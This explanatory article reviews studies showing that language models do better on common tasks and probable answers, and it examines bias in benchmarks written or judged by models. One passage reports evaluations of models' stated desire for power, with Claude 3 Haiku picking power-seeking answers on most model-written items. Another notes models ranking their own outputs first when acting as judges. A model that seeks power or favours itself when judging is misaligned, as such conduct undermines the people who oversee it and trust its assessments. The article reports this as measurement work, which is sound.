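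The probability of an output affects accuracy whenever the model has any uncertainty about the answer. It nearly always does, because a neural network rarely assigns a probability of exactly zero or one.

The probability of the input should affect accuracy less often than that of the task or the answer. A model can usually apply a skill to an input it has never processed, as long as the input resembles others. It can't when the task requires information about that particular input, such as a public figure's birthday, which no general skill can derive from the person's name. In an intermediate case, a model that has often processed the coded form of "time" but hardly ever that of "emit" may encode "time" more reliably, although the two words have the same letters.

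McCoy and colleagues therefore predicted large effects of task frequency and output probability, and a smaller and less regular effect of input probability.

### Eleven tasks and three sets of sentences

The tests of these predictions used tasks that are simple to state but unusual enough for models to make mistakes. For five of the tasks, they compared a common version with a rare one that should be about as complex.

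| Task | Common version | Rare version |
|---|---|---|
| Shift cipher | Move each letter 13 places in the alphabet | Move each letter 12 places |
| Pig Latin | Move a word's opening consonants to the end and add "ay" | Add "uv" instead |
| Acronyms | Join the first letters of a list of words | Join the second letters |
| Linear function | Multiply by 9/5 and add 32 | Multiply by 7/5 and add 31 |
| Sorting | Alphabetical order | Reverse alphabetical order |
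| Reversal | Reverse the order of a list of words | |
| Article swapping | Swap each "a", "an" or "the" with the word before it | |
| Counting | Count the words or letters in a list | |
| Multiplication | Multiply two three-digit numbers | |
| Keyboard cipher | Replace each letter with the one to its right on a keyboard | |
| Birthdays | Give a public figure's date of birth | |

Pairs of numbers that satisfy the linear function for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit often appear together in text. Shifting each letter by 13 places, known as rot-13, is popular in online forums for hiding spoilers and puzzle hints, and is over 100 times as common in Internet text as a shift of 12. In C4, alphabetical order is about 150 times as common as reverse alphabetical order.

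McCoy and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 3, Llama 3 and Gemini 1.0. They also tried two smaller models, OLMo and Llama 2, but these scored zero on most of the tasks, so there were no differences in accuracy to study.

They varied the probability of sentences without changing their length. The high-probability set was 100 sentences from Global Voices, a news service. For the medium set, they used another language model, RoBERTa, to replace some of the words with improbable ones that had the same number of letters and tokens and kept the sentence grammatical. For the low set, they shuffled the words of the medium sentences, leaving the first and last in place. For example, one sentence became "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?" in the medium set and "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" in the low set. They computed the log probabilities with GPT-2.

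The shuffled sentence contains the same words as the medium one, so a model that decodes each word separately should decode both equally well. But shuffled sentences are ungrammatical as well as rare, and a person might also make more mistakes with them. The medium set helps to address this objection because its sentences are odd but grammatical. Across the three sets, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 decoded rot-13 more accurately when the answer had a higher log probability.

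McCoy and colleagues then used logistic regression to check whether other differences between the items could explain the results. Where all the predictors applied, the model had roughly this form, with p as the probability of a correct answer:

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁ log P(output) + β₂ log P(input) + β₃ (output length) + β₄ (input length) + β₅ (task version)

The coefficient β₁ estimates how much output probability affects accuracy when the other variables in the regression are equal. A regression can adjust only for the variables researchers include, so the careful matching of the sentences supports the conclusion more strongly than the regression does.

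Many of the tasks require a model to handle single letters, but models process text as tokens, which may be whole words. In an early version of the work, which covered only GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, McCoy and colleagues asked both models to spell 1,000 words that were each a single token. GPT-3.5 spelled 99.8 percent correctly and GPT-4 99.9 percent, so an inability to spell does not explain the errors.

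### The results for GPT-4

These experiments used the June 2023 version of GPT-4, so its scores are weak evidence of what a model can do at the end of 2026. The differences between the columns are the relevant result for benchmarks.

| GPT-4's task | What differs between the columns | More probable | Less probable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding rot-13 | Output probability | 51% | 13% |
| Reversing a list of words | Output probability | 97% | 53% |
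| Swapping articles | Output probability | 83% | 2% |
| Encoding rot-13 | Input probability | 21% | 11% |
| Encoding Pig Latin | Task frequency | 42% | 23% |

Each of these percentages comes from 100 items. If the two sets of items are treated as independent samples, the 38-point gap in decoding is more than six standard errors and the 10-point gap in encoding is about two, so the evidence for the input effect in that task is much weaker. In most other tasks, input probability had little or no effect. The exception was birthdays, where it had a large effect on all five models, as the account predicts for a task that depends on remembered facts.

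McCoy and colleagues measured the effect of output probability on five tasks and found it statistically significant in 23 of the 25 combinations of task and model. The exceptions were Gemini 1.0 on shift ciphers, which it never decoded correctly, and Claude 3 on acronyms.

The errors also fit the Bayesian account. In a further test, each correct answer was an ordinary sentence with one word changed to an improbable one. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave the ordinary sentence more often than the correct one. For example, where the correct answer said that names were "chanted" for security reasons, GPT-4 decoded the word as "changed". With rare shifts, the answer often had nothing to do with the message. GPT-4 decoded one sentence about a doctor of humanities as "To be or not to be" and the lines that follow it in *Hamlet*. The account predicts such errors when the likelihood gives almost no information,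 because a famous quotation is about as probable as a long text can be.

On counting tasks, accuracy often spiked when the right answer was a multiple of ten, which people write more often than the numbers on either side. GPT-4's accuracy had a rank correlation of magnitude 0.84 with how often people write the number and 0.70 with the number's size. Frequency predicted accuracy better than size did for every model except Llama 3.

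Some of the largest differences in accuracy depended on how common the task was. With shift ciphers, GPT-4 decoded at least half the messages at each of the three most common shifts, 1, 3 and 13, and less than 3 percent at every other shift. The number of steps cannot explain the difference, because a shift of 2 requires fewer steps than a shift of 3. Claude 3 did well on some rare shifts, which suggests that it had learned a more general method, but its accuracy also peaked at 13. Even a small change to a rule could affect accuracy. Versions of Pig Latin differ only in the syllable they add to words that begin with a vowel, which may be "way", "ay", "yay" or "hay". Most of the models were better at encoding words in the versions that appear more often in text. Other groups found similar effects when they altered a familiar rule, such as the number from which a programming language starts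 counting.

McCoy and colleagues claim only that improbable tasks and answers are harder for language models, not that models are incapable of them. They therefore asked for answers directly, without prompting the model to work step by step, since comparing two conditions requires the same prompt in both but not the best prompt available. When they did ask GPT-4 to work through ciphers in steps, accuracy rose but still varied with task frequency and output probability. They also noticed, without testing it systematically, that GPT-4 did much better when it could run code, and code that shifts letters works equally well on any sentence.

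### Where written reasoning goes wrong

Writing out intermediate steps, usually called "chain of thought", might be expected to remove the effect of the prior, since each step is a small problem with an obvious answer. Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024) tested this with GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3.1 in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*. The models decoded single seven-letter words at all 25 possible shifts, writing one letter at a time before giving the whole word. Every word was exactly two tokens long, and the researchers sorted the words into five groups by their log probability under GPT-2. The most probable group included "mariner" and "paywall", and the least probable consisted of strings such as "xcbrouw".

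GPT-4 scored zero on most shifts when it answered directly and averaged 32 percent when it wrote out the letters. It was almost perfect on an equivalent task that used numbers instead of letters. It could evidently do the arithmetic, so its errors came from something about producing letters and words.

In a regression on GPT-4's answers, output probability, the shift's frequency in C4 and the number of steps all had significant effects. Accuracy fell as the shift grew from 1 to 12, then recovered towards 25, because moving 25 places back is the same as moving one place forward. Prabhakar and colleagues describe this as noisy reasoning, in which each small step has some chance of going wrong, so more steps mean more errors. The peak in accuracy at 13 is an exception to this pattern, since a shift of 13 takes the most steps in either direction.

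They attribute the peak at a shift of 13 to memorisation of a common cipher. Another possible contribution is that GPT-4 sometimes moved letters in the wrong direction, which doesn't change the answer at a shift of 13 because both directions lead to the same letter. This cannot be the whole explanation, because GPT-4 also did far better on shifts of 1 and 3 than on a shift of 2 when answering directly, and direction matters at all three.

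Their most informative result compares the letters GPT-4 wrote down with the word it then gave as its answer. Out of 100 words in each condition, the counts were:

| Shift and type of word | All letters right | Final answer right | Letters right, answer wrong | Letters wrong, answer right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, probable | 26 | 53 | 7 | 34 |
| 4, improbable | 21 | 8 | 14 | 1 |
| 13, probable | 16 | 70 | 1 | 55 |
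| 13, improbable | 16 | 26 | 9 | 19 |

At a shift of 13, GPT-4 wrote a fully correct set of letters for 16 words in each group, but its final answers were right for 70 probable words and only 26 improbable ones. Nearly all the effect of output probability therefore arose when the model combined the letters into a word. If the letters were S, T, A, Z, the model might answer "STAY", which corrects an earlier mistake if the word is "stay" but introduces one if it is "staz". This tendency raises scores on benchmarks of probable words and lowers them on benchmarks of improbable ones.

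Accuracy still depended on GPT-4 writing out the letters. When the prompt told it to work out each letter but write an asterisk in its place, accuracy fell to about the level of direct answers. Many of its answers were then probable words related to the topic, such as "encryption", or to computing more generally, such as "Instagram". Mistakes in the prompt's worked example made little difference.

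### Ceiling effects and reasoning tokens in o1

These models wrote out steps because they were prompted to. OpenAI's o1, released in preview in September 2024, was an early reasoning model, so it was a good test of whether reinforcement learning would remove the effects. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) tested o1-preview on some of the original tasks, leaving out those with so many items that they would have been expensive to run.

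Output probability still affected o1-preview's accuracy. On shift ciphers, its accuracy ranged from 47 percent for the least probable answers to 92 percent for the most probable. The model was also more accurate on more probable answers in reversal, article swapping and Pig Latin. It often scored far above earlier models, with especially large gains in article swapping.

When a model gets almost everything right, a real difference in difficulty between tasks can barely affect its accuracy. This ceiling effect makes it hard to tell whether similar, very high scores on common and rare tasks mean that task frequency has stopped mattering. On five pairs of such tasks, the two scores in each pair were similar. For acronyms, o1-preview scored 100 percent with first letters and 99.9 percent with second letters.

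To calculate the size of the problem, suppose a rare version of a task is one unit harder on the log-odds scale that logistic regression uses.

| Accuracy on the common version | Accuracy on the rare version | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 26.9% | 23.1 points |
| 90% | 76.8% | 13.2 points |
| 99% | 97.3% | 1.7 points |
| 99.9% | 99.7% | 0.2 points |

With 100 items in each condition, the gap of 1.7 points is smaller than its standard error, so an experiment would usually miss it. Gaps are also hard to detect at the bottom of the scale. This floor effect probably explains why Gemini 1.0 showed no sensitivity to output probability on ciphers it could not decode at all.

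McCoy and colleagues therefore made two of the tasks harder. In the sorting task, they used only words beginning with "i", so the model had to compare at least the second letters. It then did substantially better at alphabetical order than at reverse alphabetical order. In the cipher task, they used less probable sentences. The model had scored similarly on shifts of 12 and 13 when the answers were highly probable, but it scored higher on 13, the more common shift, when the answers were of medium or low probability.

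The formula for benchmark bias includes the spread of a model's accuracy across kinds of item, which is close to zero when the model gets nearly every item right. The mix of common and rare items therefore hardly affected o1-preview's score on the easy versions, but a researcher who used only those versions would be wrong to assume the same for harder tasks.

*A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) includes a test in which six models counted letters with and without extended reasoning. Reasoning raised pooled accuracy from 80.3 to 99.3 percent. Two Claude models answered all 500 questions correctly in both settings, so their scores could not have risen. The paper rightly lists them as untestable instead of reporting that reasoning had no effect on them.

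Another way to avoid the ceiling on accuracy is to count the tokens a reasoning model produces before it answers. Accuracy cannot rise above 100 percent, but the reasoning can keep getting longer up to the limit the developer sets. OpenAI did not let users read o1's reasoning, but it did report the length. On all four tasks that varied output probability, o1-preview tended to use more tokens for the less probable answers. It also used far more for second-letter acronyms than for first-letter ones, and for a shift of 12 than for a shift of 13, although accuracy in each pair was almost the same. However, token use was almost identical for the two versions of Pig Latin, linear functions and sorting.

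Models can use extra tokens for reasons other than an item's difficulty. In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, Dai and Fan (2026) compared 77 models with reasoning switched on and off on a task that required counting identical symbols. Reasoning used a median of 224 times as many tokens, yet the median change in how far the models could count was zero. Token counts from different models or settings are therefore a poor guide to how hard an item is. They are more informative when compared within a single model, between items of matched length, as in the o1 experiment.

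A reasoning model may keep generating tokens after it has found the right answer. *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (Musawi and Lu, 2025) reports this for QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 when they were given nonsense words in cipher. The models often rejected a correct decoding because it was not English. QwQ-32B frequently reached its token limit this way without giving an answer.

That behaviour matches one of two explanations that McCoy and colleagues offer for o1. The model's reasoning text may drift towards probable words, as GPT-4's final answers did. Or o1 may compare several lines of reasoning and favour one that leads to a plausible answer. The researchers could not decide between these explanations because o1's reasoning was hidden.

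### Evidence from newer models

No published study appears to have repeated the full set of "Embers" experiments on models released in 2025 or 2026. The o1 follow-up and the study of written reasoning share authors with the original work, so independent confirmation would be valuable.

Musawi and Lu tested shift ciphers on GPT-4o in December 2024 and on several open models, using 25 English texts and 25 texts made of random nonsense words. Most of the open models failed almost completely. When GPT-4o wrote out its steps, it decoded 100 percent of the English texts at a shift of 3, 80 percent at a shift of 6 and 68 percent at a shift of 9. For the nonsense texts, the figures were 28, 40 and 32 percent. As the Bayesian account predicts, GPT-4o decoded English more accurately than nonsense, and it decoded English most accurately at the common shift of 3. However, nonsense was no easier at that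 shift than at the others.

Musawi and Lu attribute the results to contamination, and suggest that GPT-4o had memorised how particular words look in a common cipher. The encoding results offer some support for this. An encoded text is gibberish whatever the original was, so a preference for probable outputs should give English little advantage. Yet at a shift of 3, GPT-4o correctly encoded 64 percent of the English texts and only 4 percent of the nonsense. At shifts of 6 and 9, it correctly encoded none of the English texts. Memorised pairs of words and codes would produce this pattern, which makes it an effect of input probability in the sense McCoy and colleagues describe. For decoding, memorisation and a preference for probable answers would produce much the same results.

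GPT-4o also wrote correct programs for the cipher, which gave the right answer for both English and nonsense. It could specify the procedure perfectly but made errors when carrying it out by itself. Evidence for reasoning models is limited. QwQ-32B decoded none of the nonsense texts, partly because of the token limit. DeepSeek-R1 was given only one text, which it decoded correctly but then failed to encode in five attempts.

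Counting is the only "Embers" task with results from 2026 models. Dai and Fan gave 205 models strings of identical symbols and found the length up to which each usually counted them exactly. The median was 50 and the highest 627. Claude Fable 5, released in 2026, reached 317. Accuracy was close to perfect up to a model's limit and then collapsed, so it did not peak repeatedly at multiples of ten as GPT-4's did. Beyond the limit, answers that were off by more than ten clustered on round numbers, as would happen if a model lost count and answered with a probable number.

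Some errors of this kind don't come from the wording of the answer. Beyond its limit, Gemini 3.7 Flash was often wrong by exactly 100. This error remained common when Dai and Fan asked for the number in English words or as separate digits, although both formats change the probability of the answer as text. They conclude that the model had lost the hundred before it wrote its final answer.

*List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open models, most from 2024, on shorter lists of 3 to 15 items. Wrong answers clustered on particular numbers, which differed between models. Qwen 2.5 models often moved from an odd number to a nearby even one, while Llama 3.1 tended to count too low. A single set of number frequencies in human writing could not explain all these patterns. For OLMo 2, the researchers compared the most common wrong answers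 with number frequencies in a sample of 50,000 training documents and found that the frequencies did not explain them.

They also trained a simple linear predictor on each model's internal activity. When a model gave a wrong answer, the predictor could still recover the correct count 85 to 96 percent of the time. The correct count was present in the model's activity but did not determine its answer, much as GPT-4 could write the right letters and then the wrong word. Rare inputs did not lower accuracy here, as all seven models counted random strings of letters and digits 7 to 24 percentage points more accurately than common English words, perhaps because the strings are easier to tell apart.

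Models show signs of a similar preference outside text. *RepProbe* (2026) asks models to count repeated actions in videos. Their answers had a correlation of 0.41 with how common each number word is, and 10 alone made up 13.7 percent of the answers. This correlation leaves most of the variation unexplained.

Ciphers and counting are narrow tasks, and a model that can run code has little reason to do either unaided. Planning is a broader task. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025) reports that GPT-4.1 solved 20 standard planning problems, but none after the researchers disguised the names of the objects and actions. Disguising the names makes the text less probable, but it also removes meaning that may have helped the model find a plan.

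## Test items and instructions written by language models

Researchers increasingly use language models to write benchmark items, which is faster and cheaper than paying people. A model that tends to give probable answers may also tend to write probable questions. Its items may be easier than human-written ones for every model, which would raise all the scores. They may also favor the model that wrote them, which would change the ranking. Generator self-bias is the extra score a model gets on test items it wrote.

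### From a prompt to a finished set of items

Researchers first used model-written instructions on a large scale as training data. In *Self-Instruct* (2022), a pretrained model wrote new tasks, software filtered them, and the researchers used the rest for instruction tuning. The process started from 175 hand-written instructions, according to *Principle-Driven Self-Alignment of Language Models from Scratch with Minimal Human Supervision* (2023), which extends *Self-Instruct*. *Unnatural Instructions* (2022) started from only 15 hand-made examples. The model saw three of them in each prompt and wrote a fourth. This produced 68,478 examples, and having a model rephrase them brought the total to 240,670.

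Benchmark designers now typically write a prompt, sample items from a model, filter out invalid ones and remove duplicates. Each step can exclude unusual items.

The prompt sets the range of subjects and formats for the test items, and a few examples can show only a few kinds. A prompt that also asks for the answer may lead the model to write questions it can answer. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, had models write passages in Bemba, a language spoken in Zambia, and translate them into English. When Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a reference translation along with each passage, its error score on an automatic measure of translation quality fell from 8.49 to 2.73. The scores of GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 improved much less.

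Sampling then favours typical text. Before software draws each token, it can adjust the model's probabilities with a setting called temperature, written T:

adjusted probability of x = p(x)^(1/T) ÷ Σ p(y)^(1/T)

The sum runs over every possible token y. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. A lower temperature makes probable tokens more probable, and at 0 the software always picks the most probable one. Researchers have generated test items at temperatures from 0 to 1.4. Even at a temperature of 1, a generated test can easily miss rare kinds of item. If a model writes a certain kind of question once in a thousand attempts, a set of 200 questions has an 82 percent chance of containing none.

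Filters for validity remove more items. In *CHIMERA*, Zhu, Feng and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 write difficult science and mathematics problems and kept only those that GPT-5 and o4-mini both judged well posed and correctly answered. This removes many faulty problems, but it also discards an unusual but valid problem if either model solves it incorrectly and so rejects the correct answer. Simple rules can also discard valid items. Self-Instruct dropped instructions containing words such as "image" or "graph" because a text-only model cannot process pictures, but that rule would also remove a question about graph theory.

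If g(x) is the share of generated items that are of kind x, and k(x) is the chance that an item of that kind passes the filters, the share in the finished benchmark is

b(x) = g(x) k(x) ÷ Σ g(y) k(y)

where the sum runs over every kind of item y. Suppose a model at a temperature of 1 writes common, uncommon and rare items in the 80/15/5 mix of the imaginary benchmark from the first worked example. A checking model with the same accuracies as in that example, 95, 75 and 40 percent, approves an item only if it can solve it. For simplicity, the example treats the kind of item as a single draw.

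| Stage | Common | Uncommon | Rare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling at temperature 1 | 80.0% | 15.0% | 5.0% |
| Sampling at temperature 0.7 | 90.0% | 8.2% | 1.7% |
| After one checking model | 92.6% | 6.7% | 0.7% |
| After two checking models | 94.3% | 5.4% | 0.3% |

The share of rare items falls from one in 20 to about one in 300. The last row assumes that the two checking models make independent errors. If they always failed on the same items, the second would remove no more. Real checking models are often given the proposed answer, which makes their task easier, so they may discard fewer rare items than in this calculation. Human designers who prefer verifiable answers can cause a similar loss.

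Removing duplicates partly counteracts this by cutting down the most repetitive items, but it can also discard pairs that are useful for studying rarity. Self-Instruct kept a new instruction only if its overlap with existing ones was below 0.7 on ROUGE-L, a measure based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. "Sort these words in alphabetical order" and "Sort these words in reverse alphabetical order" have an overlap of 0.92, so the rule would reject whichever came second. McCoy and colleagues used such a pair to test the effect of task frequency.

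Researchers can counter some of these losses by asking the model for variety. *Principle-Driven Self-Alignment* has the model propose topics, removes repeated ones, and then requests instructions of a specified type on each topic. Researchers can also request unusual items, such as instructions that go against convention.

### Questions about a model's behaviour

In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, Perez and colleagues (2022) used models to write 154 datasets that test behaviour, including political views and the desire for power. Each item's label records which answer shows the behaviour. Human checkers judged the labels correct 95.7 percent of the time.

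These questions have no right answers, but the formula for benchmark bias still applies if a(x) is the rate at which a model picks the answer that shows the behaviour.

An audit in 2024 compared human-written and model-written questions in 16 categories of this collection. The rate at which GPT-3.5 showed the behaviour differed by an average of 14 percentage points between the two sets, and Claude 3 Haiku's rate differed by 23. The differences were statistically significant in 14 of the categories. In the most extreme case, Haiku chose the power-seeking answer for 25 percent of the human-written questions and 88 percent of the model-written ones. However, the auditors found inverted answer keys in the power-seeking and wealth-seeking categories. An inverted key would turn a rate of 12 percent into 88, so part of this gap may be a labelling error.

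The two sets also differed in format. The human-written questions all ended with "Answer:" and some offered as many as eight options, while none of the model-written ones ended that way and they offered only two options. Any of these differences could change a model's response, whether or not the wording was more probable.

The auditors then regenerated the questions with a newer model, and the gap shrank to 2 or 3 points, but only when they gave the model topics from the human-written questions. This suggests that subject matter caused part of the difference. A claim about how often a model seeks power requires a target distribution of situations, and neither set was sampled from one, so the human-written set cannot be assumed to be the correct one.

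### Items that are easier for every model

For tests with right answers, the evidence that model-written items are easier comes mainly from reading comprehension tests. In *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025) had GPT-4-Turbo write new versions of two human-written tests. CondaQA tests whether a model understands negation, and DROP tests reasoning about quantities.

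Gill and colleagues counted a question as valid if it followed the original guidelines for human writers. The instructions written for those writers worked badly as prompts. With new prompts, only 37.5 percent of the model's questions were valid for CondaQA and 25 percent for DROP. The researchers then had the model write eight questions per passage and kept the first to pass a series of filters, each run by a model. In final samples of about 100 questions, 72.8 percent were valid for CondaQA and 88.7 percent for DROP.

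They also had the model edit passages and questions. In one CondaQA example, a fire destroys nearly all of a man's possessions except a guitar and a car. In the edited passage, the guitar burns too, which changes the answer to whether he could still play it. A model that understands the negation should answer both versions correctly. Validity was high for edits that paraphrased or removed a negation, moderate for edits that changed what it applied to, and poor for edits that added a reasoning step to a DROP question.

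Sixteen language-processing researchers then compared generated and human-written versions in random order. For paraphrases, they preferred the generated version in 32.3 percent of comparisons and the human one in 19.3 percent, and the rest were ties. Most other differences were small. Each type of CondaQA edit had only 31 comparisons, so the gap of 38.7 to 35.5 percent for edits that changed what was negated amounts to one comparison. The researchers preferred the human versions of the added reasoning steps in DROP.

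The generated versions won in every category when Gill and colleagues counted only pairs in which the generated version was clearly valid. That comparison drops the generator's failures but keeps any weak human versions, so it favours the generator. Gill and colleagues think the generated edits did well because they were simpler and followed the guidelines more closely.

To compare difficulty, the researchers used only generated items that one of them had judged valid and for which at least two of three paid annotators agreed on the answer. They then tested five models. A CondaQA bundle is one question asked about four versions of a passage, and a model gets credit only if it answers all four correctly. The DROP score gives partial credit for overlapping words.

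| Model | CondaQA accuracy: human | CondaQA accuracy: generated | CondaQA bundles: human | CondaQA bundles: generated | DROP: human | DROP: generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 76.7 | 79.7 | 39.5 | 45.5 | 59.3 | 81.8 |
| GPT-4o | 69.8 | 84.1 | 37.2 | 47.7 | 61.7 | 84.8 |
| o3-mini | 72.4 | 83.1 | 41.9 | 52.3 | 74.3 | 90.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 81.0 | 81.4 | 51.2 | 36.4 | 50.5 | 74.6 |
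| Qwen2.5-72B | 70.7 | 76.3 | 39.5 | 38.6 | 57.9 | 75.8 |

Every model scored higher on the generated questions, by an average of about 7 points on CondaQA and 21 on DROP. GPT-4-Turbo wrote the questions, but a model's advantage on its own questions does not explain the higher scores, because GPT-4-Turbo's gain was the second smallest on CondaQA and two other models gained more on DROP.

The ranking on CondaQA also changed. GPT-4o had the lowest accuracy on the human questions and the highest on the generated ones. Llama had the best bundle score on the human version and the worst on the generated one. The percentages imply that each set had only 43 or 44 bundles. Llama's drop of 14.8 points is therefore about 1.4 standard errors if the sets are treated as independent, so it could be due to chance. On DROP, the five models ranked in the same order by average score on both versions.

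The DROP gap may have causes other than human authorship. The people who wrote the original DROP questions had to write ones that BiDAF, an older reading model, could not answer, but Gill and colleagues did not require this of GPT-4-Turbo. Their own filters probably removed harder-than-average questions by dropping those on which annotators disagreed. They also note that their step-by-step prompts may have made the questions more valid but easier.

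### Items that favour their author

Comparing raw scores cannot separate self-bias from easier questions, because a model's score rises in both cases. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SILENCER*, therefore measured each model against a group of reference models:

relative score = model's accuracy ÷ average accuracy of the reference models

self-bias = relative score on its own benchmark − relative score on a human-made benchmark

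Suppose a model scores 84 percent on a test it wrote, where the reference models average 70, and 66 percent on a human-made test, where they average 60. Its relative scores are 1.20 and 1.10, so its self-bias is 0.10. Its raw score is 18 points higher on its own test, but most of that difference is because the test is easier for all the models.

Yuan and colleagues had seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash, write their own versions of MATH and MMLU-Pro. Measured against the original benchmarks, self-bias averaged 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding. If the reference models average 60 percent, a self-bias of 0.103 equals about 6 percentage points.

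The human-made benchmarks are an imperfect baseline. Some models did relatively badly on tests that other models wrote, and Yuan and colleagues attribute this to contamination, which had inflated those models' scores on the human-made versions. Such contamination makes a model's measured self-bias too low.

They tested three possible sources of self-bias separately. To measure the effect of language style, they had each model paraphrase the human-made questions and kept the human answers. To measure the effect of question domain, they used each model's own questions but had o3-mini, standing in for human annotators, rephrase and answer them. To measure the effect of wrong labels, they kept the human questions and used each model's own answers as the answer key.

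| Source | Mathematics | Language understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | 0.092 | 0.055 |
| Question domain | 0.025 | 0.008 |
| Language style | 0.021 | 0.006 |
| Self-bias measured directly | 0.103 | 0.058 |

The three parts add up to more than the measured total, so they must overlap. Wrong labels made up 67 percent of the sum of the three in mathematics and 80 percent in language understanding. If a model makes the same mistake when it writes the answer key and when it takes the test, it gets credit for a wrong answer, and another model that answers correctly is marked wrong. This could happen often, because o3-mini judged only 87.7 percent of the generated labels correct.

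Of the sources of self-bias, language style is the most closely related to text probability, and it had the smallest effect. Familiar wording may contribute to this bias, but benchmark designers would gain more from checking the answers.

Yuan and colleagues' remedy, also called Silencer, combines items from several models. The models share lists of topics, paraphrase one another's questions and use one another's answers to correct the labels. Silencer then pools the benchmarks, giving more weight to those whose results agree most closely with the pooled results. Across three tasks and two methods of generating items, Silencer reduced average self-bias from 0.113 to 0.009. The correlation between models' scores on the generated and human-made benchmarks rose from 0.655 to 0.833.

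Most of the reduction in self-bias came from pooling. In the main mathematics experiment, the shared topics, paraphrases and corrected labels together lowered self-bias only from 0.121 to 0.100. Pooling then lowered it to 0.022, and weighting lowered it further to 0.014. Much of the drop from pooling is due to dilution, since each model writes only a fraction of the pooled items. With three models writing items, dividing 0.100 by three gives 0.033, close to the 0.031 that Yuan and colleagues measured for a simple pool. Quadrupling the benchmark's size without adding more item-writing models barely changed the self-bias of a simple pool.

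Pooling benchmarks written by different models does not add the kinds of questions that all the models leave out. If all seven models rarely write questions about obscure facts, the pooled benchmark will also contain few of them.

### Bias from the test set and bias from the judge

Many tasks have no answer key, so a model often both writes the items and grades the responses. Xu and colleagues studied these roles separately in translation between English and languages with relatively little online text, including Bemba and Aymara. They measured bias from the test set by having each model write the source texts and scoring the translations with an independent automatic measure. They measured bias from the judge by having each model grade translations of human-written texts.

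Their measure is based on rankings of Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4. For each model, it is the model's rank on its own test, or by its own judgement, minus its average rank on the other two models' tests or by their judgements. First place is rank 1, so a negative number means that the model ranks higher on its own test or by its own judgement.

| Source of bias | Direction | Gemini | GPT | Claude |
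|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test set | Into English | −0.17 | −0.24 | −0.09 |
| Judge | Into English | −0.30 | −0.44 | −0.30 |
| Test set | From English | 0.02 | 0.05 | −0.08 |
| Judge | From English | −0.11 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

For translation into English, the bias from the judge was larger than the bias from the test set for all three models. When the same model wrote the test set and judged the translations, the bias was larger than from its test set alone, and each model ranked itself first on average. In the other direction, where the models wrote the source texts in English, there was little bias of either kind.

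Xu and colleagues trace the difference to how well the models write in each language. The models' English passages were varied, while those in Bemba and Aymara were repetitive in ways that differed between models. The repetition was bad enough to count as a breakdown in 22.3 percent of Gemini's passages, 5.8 percent of GPT's and none of Claude's. When Xu and colleagues replaced the 50 most repetitive passages from each model with its 50 most varied, the test-set bias shrank from −0.240 to −0.170 for Gemini and from −0.296 to −0.195 for GPT. For Claude, it went from −0.205 to 0.045.

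This agrees with the small style effect that Yuan and colleagues found. A model seems to gain little from having written the test when the labels are correct and the test is in a language that models write well. Self-bias was also low when the three models ranked much weaker open models, except that GPT-4.1 was biased towards Qwen3-32B. The problem is therefore most serious when people use a model to rank itself against close competitors.

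### Items based on documents

Designers can also reduce the model's control over the choice of subject by supplying a source document. In *Grounding Generative Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora*, Majurski and Matuszek (2025) split a document into sections, had a model list the topics in each, and then requested a question on each topic. An obscure fact is more likely to be included if it is in the document than if the model has to think of it unprompted.

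They tested the method on passages from 12 existing datasets that already had human-written questions. Model rankings on multiple-choice questions written by a mixture of language models nearly matched those on the human-written questions, with a rank correlation of 0.91. For open-ended questions, the correlation was only 0.61. The comparison may overstate the agreement, because a language model had reworded most of the human questions to make sense without the passage and had written their wrong options.

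A further test, which used textbooks to recreate six MMLU-Pro subjects, had a rank correlation of 0.83. Of 120 questions checked by hand, 111 were well formed and had the correct answer.

The method can also produce very easy items. GPT-4.1-mini wrote such long, detailed questions that nearly every model scored close to 100 percent. Majurski and Matuszek suggest that the extra detail points the model towards the answer. In CondaQA, however, the human questions were longer and harder than the generated ones, so length alone does not explain why generated questions are easier.

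A high rank correlation is good evidence that a generated benchmark can replace a human-made one for comparing models, but not that its scores are accurate, because adding 15 points to every score would leave the ranking unchanged. The correlation also cannot reveal missing items if the human-made benchmark leaves out the same ones.

### Whether rated quality shows difficulty or coverage

Model judges sometimes rate generated problems above human-written ones. Zhu and colleagues compared problems written by GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro with problems from Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult expert-written test. Each judge ranked three problems at a time, one from each source, for clarity, well-posedness and depth of reasoning. The best problem received 3 points and the worst 1.

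| Judge | Humanity's Last Exam | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 1.14 | 2.67 | 2.20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.30 | 2.53 | 2.18 |

A preference for problems written by the same model family cannot fully explain the result, because Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked GPT-5's problems above Gemini's. But o4-mini was not an independent judge of GPT-5's problems, because it had already approved them when Zhu and colleagues filtered them.

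The ratings did not match difficulty. Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model, solved 37.5 percent of the generated problems and 7.3 percent of the text questions in Humanity's Last Exam. The two sets cover different mixes of subjects, so this is not a controlled comparison, but the higher-rated problems were clearly not harder for this model. Gill and colleagues found a similar mismatch. Experts often preferred generated edits, but models scored higher on the generated benchmark.

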